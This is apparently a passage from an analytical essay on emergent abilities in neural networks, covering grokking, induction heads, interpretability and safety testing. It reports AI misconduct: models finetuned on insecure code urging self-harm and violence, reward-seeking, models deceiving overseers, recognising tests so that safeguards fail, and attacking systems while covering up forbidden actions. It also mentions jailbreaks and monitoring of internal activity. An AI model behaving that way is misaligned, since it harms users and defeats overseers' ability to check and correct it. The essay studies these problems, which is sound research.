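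A related toy model, *Physics of RL*, also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when variety and initial frequency are plotted on logarithmic axes. If real training behaved this way, a developer could estimate beforehand how much variety is too much. But the developer would need to know how often the model seeks reward before training begins, and the tendency may be too rare to show up in any test.

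## Whether suddenly acquired abilities can be explained by a network's parts

Hendrycks's claim about complex systems concerns a network's parts, but forecasters mostly study its scores. A surprising benchmark result is poor evidence for the claim, because people might have foreseen the ability if they had examined the parts. A better test is whether the parts can explain an ability that appeared suddenly. Researchers have run this test most thoroughly on grokking.

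### How a network learned clock arithmetic

Grokking is one of Steinhardt's four examples of qualitative change, and Hendrycks cites it as a tipping point. Steinhardt, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed how one case of it works in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 makes 17.

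There are 113² = 12,769 such problems, and the main network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It places each number n on a circle at the angle

θ(n) = 360° × kn / 113

where k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 14, the number 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, and 38.2° is the angle of 17. The circle takes care of subtracting 113.

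The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 70 and 60 this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is highest when they match. With one frequency, some wrong answers land almost on top of the right one, so the network uses five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If all five count equally, the scores for 70 + 60 look like this:

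| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, and it gets only about half the score of the right one.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing the output of those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever the explanation leaves out was, if anything, hurting performance.

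Knowing the frequencies, the researchers could look back over training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when the output lacks those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Together they divide the training run into three phases:

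| Epochs | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The network learns the training answers without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but the loss on unseen problems stays flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | The network sheds the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen problems drops suddenly |

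Weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, seems to drive the shift from memorised answers to the trigonometric circuit. The circuit solves the problems with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar rule, the networks did not grok.

The loss on unseen problems, which is a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly, so the jump did not come from the choice of scoring rule. Progress was smooth for thousands of epochs before the jump, but measuring it required knowing which frequencies to look at.

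### Explaining a jump and predicting one

Calculating the restricted loss requires knowing the five frequencies, which researchers identified from the finished network, so someone who stopped the run at epoch 5,000 could not have calculated it. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. But this measure rose sharply only during clean-up, so it would have given little warning. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says this kind of work generally has the same limitation, because researchers derive the measure at the end of training and then apply it to earlier stages.

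A later account of grokking did lead to predictions. Varma and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, because it has to store each one, while the generalising circuit needs about the same weights for any number. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, should therefore favour memorising when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues predicted two effects from this and then confirmed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has already grokked loses the ability when its training continues on a smaller set of examples. In "semi-grokking", accuracy on unseen problems rises late but only part of the way.

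The researchers used an account of the parts to predict something new about the whole before they saw it, which is the kind of inference that Hendrycks argues people can't make in practice. But the networks were small and the tasks simple, and Nanda and colleagues warn that their own analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to only one task.

### Induction heads

Researchers have also traced a sudden change in language models' in-context learning to specific attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information forward from some of the earlier tokens. Lu and colleagues consider in-context learning the common source of most supposed emergent abilities.

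*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to write B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head can then find a token whose record matches the current token, and copy it. For example, when the name "Dursley" recurs in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the two heads can complete it from its first appearance. The method works for any two tokens, even in random sequences, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

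To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared the average loss on the 500th token of a text with that on the 50th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token better. For most of the 34 transformers they analysed, this gap in loss grew abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The typical probability of the true token was at first no more than 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50, and then about 50% higher. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change also produced a visible bump in the overall loss, which learning a skill as rarely needed as arithmetic would not do.

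Something else could have caused both changes, so Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads were responsible. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, because they have no earlier layer to supply the record of preceding tokens. The researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the preceding token into its search. If induction heads caused the improvement, it should then appear in one-layer models and come sooner in deeper ones, and it did. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that, in models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

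The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 saved copies from each training run, so the match in timing could be a coincidence. Layers may also first learn to work together at this point, producing induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

Even if induction heads account for most learning from context, they don't fully explain the abilities in the 2022 survey. Olsson and colleagues measured how much context lowers the loss, while Lu and colleagues tested whether models could do a task from examples. The reduction in loss settled at about 0.4 in both small and large models, but only the large GPT-3 models could use solved examples to add three-digit numbers. Induction heads may be necessary for using examples, but something else must have changed as models got larger.

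Induction heads appear abruptly during training, and interaction between their parts may help explain why. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected internal activity fixed throughout training to see what depended on it. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to form an induction head. Such interaction can make smooth growth look sudden. For example, if a mechanism's strength were the product of three components, it would be only about 0.03 when each was at 0.3, but about 0.73 when each was at 0.9.

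Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived how long an induction head takes to emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training can change the parameters only within a 19-dimensional space, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence. The time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should require about four times as much training. Nanda and colleagues could not make such a forecast for grokking. The result is also a good example of coarse-graining, since three variables describe the emergence in place of all the network's parameters. Nobody has shown that three would be enough for an ordinary language model.

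### Parts in isolation and parts together

Hendrycks defines a complex system by what people cannot derive from its isolated components. Read literally, this definition covers grokking and induction heads, but it also covers a bicycle, which Hendrycks uses as his example of a system that people can understand through its parts. Someone who looked only at a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 14 could not tell that the network is adding. An induction head is useless without the earlier head that records preceding tokens, just as a bicycle chain is useless without the rest of the bicycle.

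*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes component analysis as studying each component and then mentally reassembling the system. Anthropic (2023) similarly described the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding what each component does and how the components interact. The textbook quotes the philosopher Paul Cilliers's claim that cutting up a system "destroys what it seeks to understand". Yet in an earlier paper, Olsson and colleagues had mathematically broken small transformers down into their parts, which showed them how the two heads work together.

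So besides the word "isolated," Hendrycks's argument needs the claim that the interactions in a large network are too many and too disorderly for anyone to reassemble. He makes the corresponding claim about the brain, which has some 86 billion neurons with thousands of connections each. He argues that even a very good understanding of individual neurons would not let anyone derive what a brain can do.

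### The argument that explanations won't scale

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply this reasoning to current models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that researchers want an explanation detailed enough to cover a huge model and short enough for a person to grasp. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

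The clock-arithmetic network fits this argument. It has over 200,000 parameters but a short explanation, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code. Finding a short explanation for this network therefore doesn't show that one exists for a network whose task has no simple rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

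But explaining one ability doesn't require compressing the whole model. A developer who wants to know how a model adds needs to understand only the parts involved in adding. A collection of such explanations could be useful even if it were far too long for anyone to remember, as long as people or software could search it.

The essay's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops rare cases, but much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and safety failures often occur in them. An explanation that covers 95% of a model's behaviour could therefore miss the behaviour that matters for safety.

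Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record after more than a decade, with returns that have been "roughly nonexistent". Three of their examples concern language models:

- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the model BERT. On a different set of texts, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded to other kinds of sentence.
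- In 2023, DeepMind researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It took them months, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a method described below, after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

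These failures are real, and the first is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a neuron has a single job. But the list omits grokking and induction heads, the two cases most relevant to sudden abilities. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that the firm evidence in both cases comes from small models.

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on its Transformer Circuits Thread that took component analysis well beyond toy networks. One introduced a way to trace the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt. The other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. But a trace of one response is narrower than the explanation of clock arithmetic, which covers every possible problem. To explain an ability with such traces, researchers would have to show that the same mechanism operates across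 many prompts, including unusual ones.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and largely ignores the circuits that produce them.

A simple version of the method works as follows. Researchers give a model many pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest statements. For each input they record the network's internal activity h, a long list of numbers, and then they subtract one average from the other:

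v = (average h on honest inputs) − (average h on dishonest inputs)

To estimate how honest the model is being on a new input, they multiply the new h by v, entry by entry, and add up the products. To make the model more honest, they add a multiple of v to its activity while it runs. For example, with only two neurons and averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). A state of (2, 2) would score 2, and adding v would move it to (4, 1), which scores 7.

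According to the AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks's group and others have used such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. The essay also notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that how components are organised matters more than any individual component. Redundant copies, part of what the textbook calls distributed functionality, would produce the same result, and they would make component analysis harder but not impossible.

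The two approaches differ less sharply than the essay suggests. In later mechanistic research, Nanda changed the Othello-playing model's internal representation of the board by adding a vector, a technique also used in representation engineering.

Representation engineering is also limited in its ability to find abilities that nobody has thought of, because researchers have to choose a concept before they can collect the contrasting inputs. It can find honesty, for example, because someone thought to look for it. Tracing circuits doesn't automatically reveal such abilities either, but researchers may come across a step they did not expect, as Nanda and colleagues did with trigonometry.

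### Are single neurons readable after all?

By 2023 many researchers had stopped using the neuron as their unit of analysis, because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. To separate these concepts, they trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activity as a short list of features.

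Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Steinhardt also co-authored, found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata also helped discover the example that first persuaded many people of superposition,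 in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car over neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this interpretation was wrong.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single job that expanded, but a stricter definition might make it two. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number.

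In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Bible. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

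They also tested how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so Hendrycks is right that the storage is distributed. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. He had treated distributed storage as a reason to expect that individual neurons would not represent anything specific, and that doesn't follow in these models.

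Even if individual neurons can be interpreted, researchers still have to work out how they combine. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts in use raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. Twenty times as many neurons can form about 400 times as many pairs, and explaining the whole system from its neurons requires finding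 out which of those pairs matter.

A 2.9% rise in the loss may also be more harmful than it sounds. In the quantization model's worked example, losing a skill that matters in one prediction out of 640 raised the average loss by only about 0.2%. A model could lose about fourteen such skills without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases, because the neurons that researchers set aside as unimportant could include the ones behind an unusual and dangerous ability.

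Some of this work is already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through finetuning. Most of the "unlearning" methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide a model's cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it. Studying the network's parts therefore revealed an ability that a developer would have missed by looking only at the model's answers.

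These findings, however, are about models that already exist. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an early paper on transformer circuits suggested reverse engineering might even help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. A catalogue of neurons isn't enough to forecast an ability, because researchers would also need to know which neurons and connections a larger model will form. Muşat and colleagues worked this out for one mechanism in a very simple setting.

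### What interpretability teams now aim for

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, announced that it was switching from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by experiment.

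Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude has a mental "workspace" for thoughts that don't appear in its output.

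Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended something close to this in 2025, and they could reasonably see it as support for their advice. But it isn't much evidence that component analysis fails, because Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to investigate such incidents now. The team also expects developers to learn less from reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. The team therefore wants to monitor internal activity directly. A monitor that recognises a few warning signs can be useful even when nobody can explain the rest of the network.

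## What remains of the argument if the jumps are artifacts

The complex-systems argument depends less on sudden jumps in ability than the heated dispute over metrics might suggest. We can test this by assuming that the jumps are entirely artifacts of the metrics, so that every ability that seemed to arrive suddenly had been improving steadily on some continuous measure. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the loss curve itself bends on some tasks.

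### Simple systems that jump and complex ones that don't

A complex system can grow without any sudden change. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses economies as a standard example of complex systems, because inflation and interest rates come from many transactions and nobody could derive them by studying each person or firm separately. Steinhardt's example of gradual emergence is specialised work, which develops in economies over generations. A village blacksmith may also mend ploughs and pull teeth, and as the population grows, each of these slowly becomes a separate job. A graph of the number of occupations against population might show no sudden change, but the economy would be just as complex.

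A light switch is the opposite case. The light stays off for most of the lever's travel, then comes on when two contacts meet. This change is sharper than any in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, but an electrician can explain it completely by opening the switch.

The benchmark results are more like old-fashioned Christmas lights, which are wired in a single loop so that one dead bulb breaks the circuit. If each of ten bulbs works independently with probability p, the whole string lights up with probability p¹⁰, the same formula as for ten-token answers. Slightly better bulbs can therefore make the string far more likely to work, and component analysis predicts this steep rise exactly from the reliability of the bulbs.

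The same formula derives a model's score on whole answers from its accuracy on single tokens. But tokens are parts of an answer, not of the network, and the formula doesn't explain how the network came to predict each token correctly with probability p.

### What each step of the argument loses

The argument starts from the claim that networks gain abilities no one predicted as they grow. Finding a smooth measure afterwards doesn't change the fact that forecasters missed those abilities, but finding the right measure in time may let them predict the next one.

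That can be hard. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (not the survey of the same title discussed earlier), describes a RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The models of the time did not seem to help. Developing and running such trials took almost a year from GPT-4's release, and there is no obvious continuous measure that researchers could have used on smaller models to predict at what scale the result would change.

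Forecasts can also be badly wrong when the test already exists. The CSET explainer recounts that Steinhardt ran forecasting competitions with money at stake. In 2021, researchers dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Two rounds are too few to show that forecasters had learned to predict progress, but the first is a reminder that people can fail to predict an improvement whether it is gradual or sudden.

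An ability can also be new without appearing suddenly. CSET's explainer points out that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, which they acquired through many small improvements. Even so, someone watching a class of five-year-olds would have trouble picking out the future professionals.

The argument's next step is that unpredicted abilities are a hallmark of complex systems. Hendrycks writes in his textbook that emergent features often "turn on" as a system grows. Without the jumps, his definition of emergence stands, but GPT-3's arithmetic becomes poor evidence. The network can still do addition that no single neuron can do. But no single transistor in a pocket calculator can add three-digit numbers either, and engineers understand calculators well. The comparison with a complex system therefore also requires that nobody can derive the ability from the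 parts, which test scores never showed.

The CSET explainer accepts that neural networks are emergent in this older sense, because their behaviour is hard to predict from their billions of parameters, but adds that the same is true of every ability a network learns. If so, the label is as broad as Havlík's and applies to a model's grasp of grammar as much as to any dangerous skill.

Self-organised criticality is the only other hallmark that relied on jumps, and the case for it was already the weakest. The evidence for nonlinearity, feedback, self-organisation, distributed functionality, scalable structure and adaptive behaviour doesn't involve sudden abilities. The textbook also no longer needs to explain the smooth loss as an average over many jumps, since an average of smooth curves is smooth.

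The remaining premise is that component analysis fails on complex systems, which is true by definition. Whether networks fit that definition depends on what researchers find inside them, so the conclusion that safety work can't rely on component analysis has the same support as before.

### Abilities that people discover late

Hendrycks seems to have anticipated part of this. He writes in the textbook that capabilities can be difficult to predict, whether they "develop suddenly or are discovered suddenly". A capability can be discovered suddenly without a jump in the model.

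For example, testers who examined GPT-4 before OpenAI added safety measures found that it could draft phishing messages and give detailed guidance on planning attacks. Users have found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, months after a model's release. Others found that models do better at mathematics if a prompt asks them to think step by step. In the last two cases, people discovered new prompts and the parameters need not have changed, so there is no curve of score against scale for a metric to distort.

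Late discoveries are a good reason to keep testing a finished model, but they are weak evidence of complexity, because even a simple system can keep surprising people if it has a very large number of possible inputs. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet players have been finding new ideas in the game for centuries.

### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning provides a stronger case of unpredicted behaviour. Developers normally expect finetuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and little else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers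 call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model finetuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as the code itself.

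Researchers measure this effect using thresholds. Typically, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues warn that the resulting rates depend on the grader, the thresholds and the questions. But the thresholds can't explain why the effect exists. The same researchers finetuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause it, and for twelve of these datasets they also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The second copies showed almost no misalignment. The same thresholds applied to both copies, so they could exaggerate a difference between the copies but couldn't create one.

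Domingues and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the finetuning data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalised if it only gives more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in what they did wrong. Earlier work had found that finetuning on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while finetuning on incorrect advice produces models that make directly harmful recommendations. So a forecaster who correctly predicted the overall rate could still miss the particular danger. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

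It is still unclear how widespread the effect is. Domingues and colleagues describe it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. These two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation in severity (0.67² ≈ 0.45). Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training earlier could prevent the misalignment and keep over 90% of task performance.

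Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Other researchers had reported that a little further training quickly makes such models behave well again, but most of this recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. They also found that sudden changes inside the network, which others had treated as a signature of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with bad behaviour. These findings are a reason for caution about using emergent misalignment as evidence of phase transitions, but they don't undermine the simpler point that narrow training had broad effects that few people would have guessed.

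Researchers have since explained part of it by studying the models' internal activity. "Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace" identifies a small set of directions in that activity that is present before finetuning and common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions throughout finetuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been finetuned produced misalignment, which rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%.

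Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before finetuning could predict in some detail how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some of the surprise was therefore avoidable in principle, though nobody would have known to look for emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it.

Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that training can produce unpredicted behaviour, but not that such behaviour is impossible to explain by examining the model's internals. The explanation also uses patterns across many neurons instead of individual ones, which Hendrycks could reasonably count in favour of representation engineering, the top-down method he recommends.

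### Could any curve count against the view?

The textbook counts both sudden abilities and smooth scaling laws as signs of complexity, so a sceptic may suspect that an advocate of the complex-systems view could interpret any graph that way.

Probability theory limits how far anyone can do this consistently. If C is the claim that networks are complex systems and J is the claim that their abilities jump, then

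P(C) = P(C | J) P(J) + P(C | not J) P(not J)

If finding jumps would raise someone's confidence that networks are complex systems, finding that there are none must lower it, because their initial confidence is a weighted average of the two results. For example, suppose 80% of complex systems and 40% of simple ones show jumps, and someone starts out 50% confident that networks are complex. Jumps would raise this to 67%, and their absence would lower it to 25%. If the shares were 60% and 50%, the results would be 55% and 44%, so the jumps would hardly matter either way. Simple systems such as light switches and strings of bulbs also show jumps, which suggests that the second pair of shares is nearer the truth, though nobody has measured them.

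A power law is not decisive evidence of a complex system either. Students can fully understand a pendulum from a few facts about gravity, yet it follows a power law. The time it takes to swing back and forth grows as the square root of its length, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing.

Defenders of the complex-systems view can reply that the two hallmarks describe different quantities. The loss is an average and a single ability is a detail, and many complex systems, such as the weather, are regular on average and irregular in detail. On this reading, the view predicts a smooth curve for the loss and irregular curves for individual abilities. But if the jumps are artifacts of the metric, the curves for individual abilities are smooth too, and the prediction has failed. Defenders would then have to argue instead that nobody can forecast individual abilities in time,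 which people can at least test by making forecasts.

A better reply is that the view is about whether people can derive a network's behaviour from its parts, so curves are not the right test of it. Successful derivations would count against it. If researchers could regularly use a large model's components to predict its abilities before any test revealed them, the view would be wrong about that model. Varma and colleagues did something similar for grokking in small networks. The textbook allows for this outcome when it describes how superconductivity stopped being a complex phenomenon. But defenders would make the claim untestable if they answered every success by saying that the system had not been complex after all. To avoid this, they need to say in advance which abilities of which models they expect researchers to be unable to explain.

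In 2022, Steinhardt had only four historical examples of qualitative change in AI, so he looked at how common such change is in other sciences. He found it throughout biology, which he considers the closest comparison because evolution, like training, combines simple parts in complicated ways. For example, no small molecule could carry oxygen as efficiently as haemoglobin does, and a fruit fly's eye, with about 16,000 cells, is near the minimum resolution for detecting objects. This comparison doesn't depend on benchmark scores, and Steinhardt says it moved his views about as much as the four AI examples did.

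He also noticed that findings in biology and physics often hold in new circumstances despite emergence, while findings in economics often don't. He suspected that this depends on how easily researchers can run controlled experiments, which are easier to run on neural networks than on cells or economies. He therefore expected machine learning to turn out more like biology. He wrote that a strong indicator would be whether researchers found important, robust regularities within five years, and whether these survived repeated phase transitions. The discoveries could come from a new science of machine learning, from interpretability or from engineers.

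The five years end in 2027, and the results so far are mixed. Scaling laws for the loss have held up well enough for OpenAI to forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, though researchers already knew of such laws in 2022. Induction heads appeared in most of the transformers that Olsson and colleagues examined. But Lourie and colleagues found regular improvement on only a minority of downstream tasks, and the trend in METR's time horizons has not been steady. Regularities in averages have held up better than regularities in particular abilities. If the jumps were artifacts, this part of the test also becomes easier to pass, because a regularity had fewer real phase transitions to survive.

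### Which safety measures still make sense

People who see networks as complex systems draw several practical conclusions, and these depend on different properties:

| Safety measure | What has to be true | What changes if the jumps are artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Test models at every scale | Larger models can do things that smaller ones can't | Developers may get more warning |
| Search for hidden abilities after training | People don't know everything a finished model can do | Nothing |
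| Don't assume that alignment carries over to larger models | Behaviour can change in important ways with size, at any speed | Developers may see the change coming |
| Use layered defences | Some failures will be unforeseen | Nothing |
| Rely less on component analysis | Nobody can, in practice, derive a network's behaviour from its parts | Very little |

The choice of metric matters most for **testing at every scale**. Hendrycks warns in the textbook that people may have little time to react to a jump in abilities. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the attack about once in 1,250 attempts, and a developer who runs 100 attempts will probably see none succeed. At 90% per step, it succeeds about one time in eight. A developer who had also measured single steps would have seen the 70% success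 rate and had reason to worry. If the metric-artifact claim is right, developers can get advance warning, but only if they have identified the steps and measured them.

**The search for hidden abilities** is necessary even if every ability grows smoothly, because failing to find an ability doesn't show that it is absent. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures this is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts by users. The calculation covers only the kind of prompt that the tester tried. Hendrycks suggests planting hidden functions in models to check whether researchers' tests can find them.

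Alignment may fail to carry over to larger models through gradual change as well as sudden change. Steinhardt gave an example of the gradual case in 2023. If developers first train a model with human evaluators who make many mistakes, and slowly replace them with better ones, the model could learn to fool the early evaluators and then improve its deception a little at a time. He recommends careful oversight from the start, so that a model could deceive its overseers only by departing sharply from its usual behaviour. One reader replied that no oversight will be good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers. That is a serious objection to the remedy, but the danger Steinhardt describes is still greater if abilities improve smoothly, because the model can always get slightly better at deception.

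Layered defences make sense whenever some failures are hard to foresee, which is why engineers use them in aircraft. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent. An unforeseen ability could make those mistakes less independent. For example, if a model learned to recognise when someone was testing it, several safeguards that rely on tests might fail together. This is a reason for developers to choose safeguards that work in different ways, whether or not such an ability arrives suddenly.

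The case for relying less on component analysis never depended on score curves. Smooth growth would help component analysis slightly, because small models would then contain early forms of an ability that researchers could study before it became dangerous. However, the work on grokking suggests that these early forms are hard to recognise without knowing what the finished mechanism looks like.

### Emergence in policy documents

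In December 2023, leaders of the US House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that had begun working on AI safety. According to the CSET explainer, the letter described the 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", referring to the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. This overstates their result, since they allowed that language models might still have emergent abilities. A policymaker who read the letter could easily have concluded that unexpected abilities were no longer a concern.

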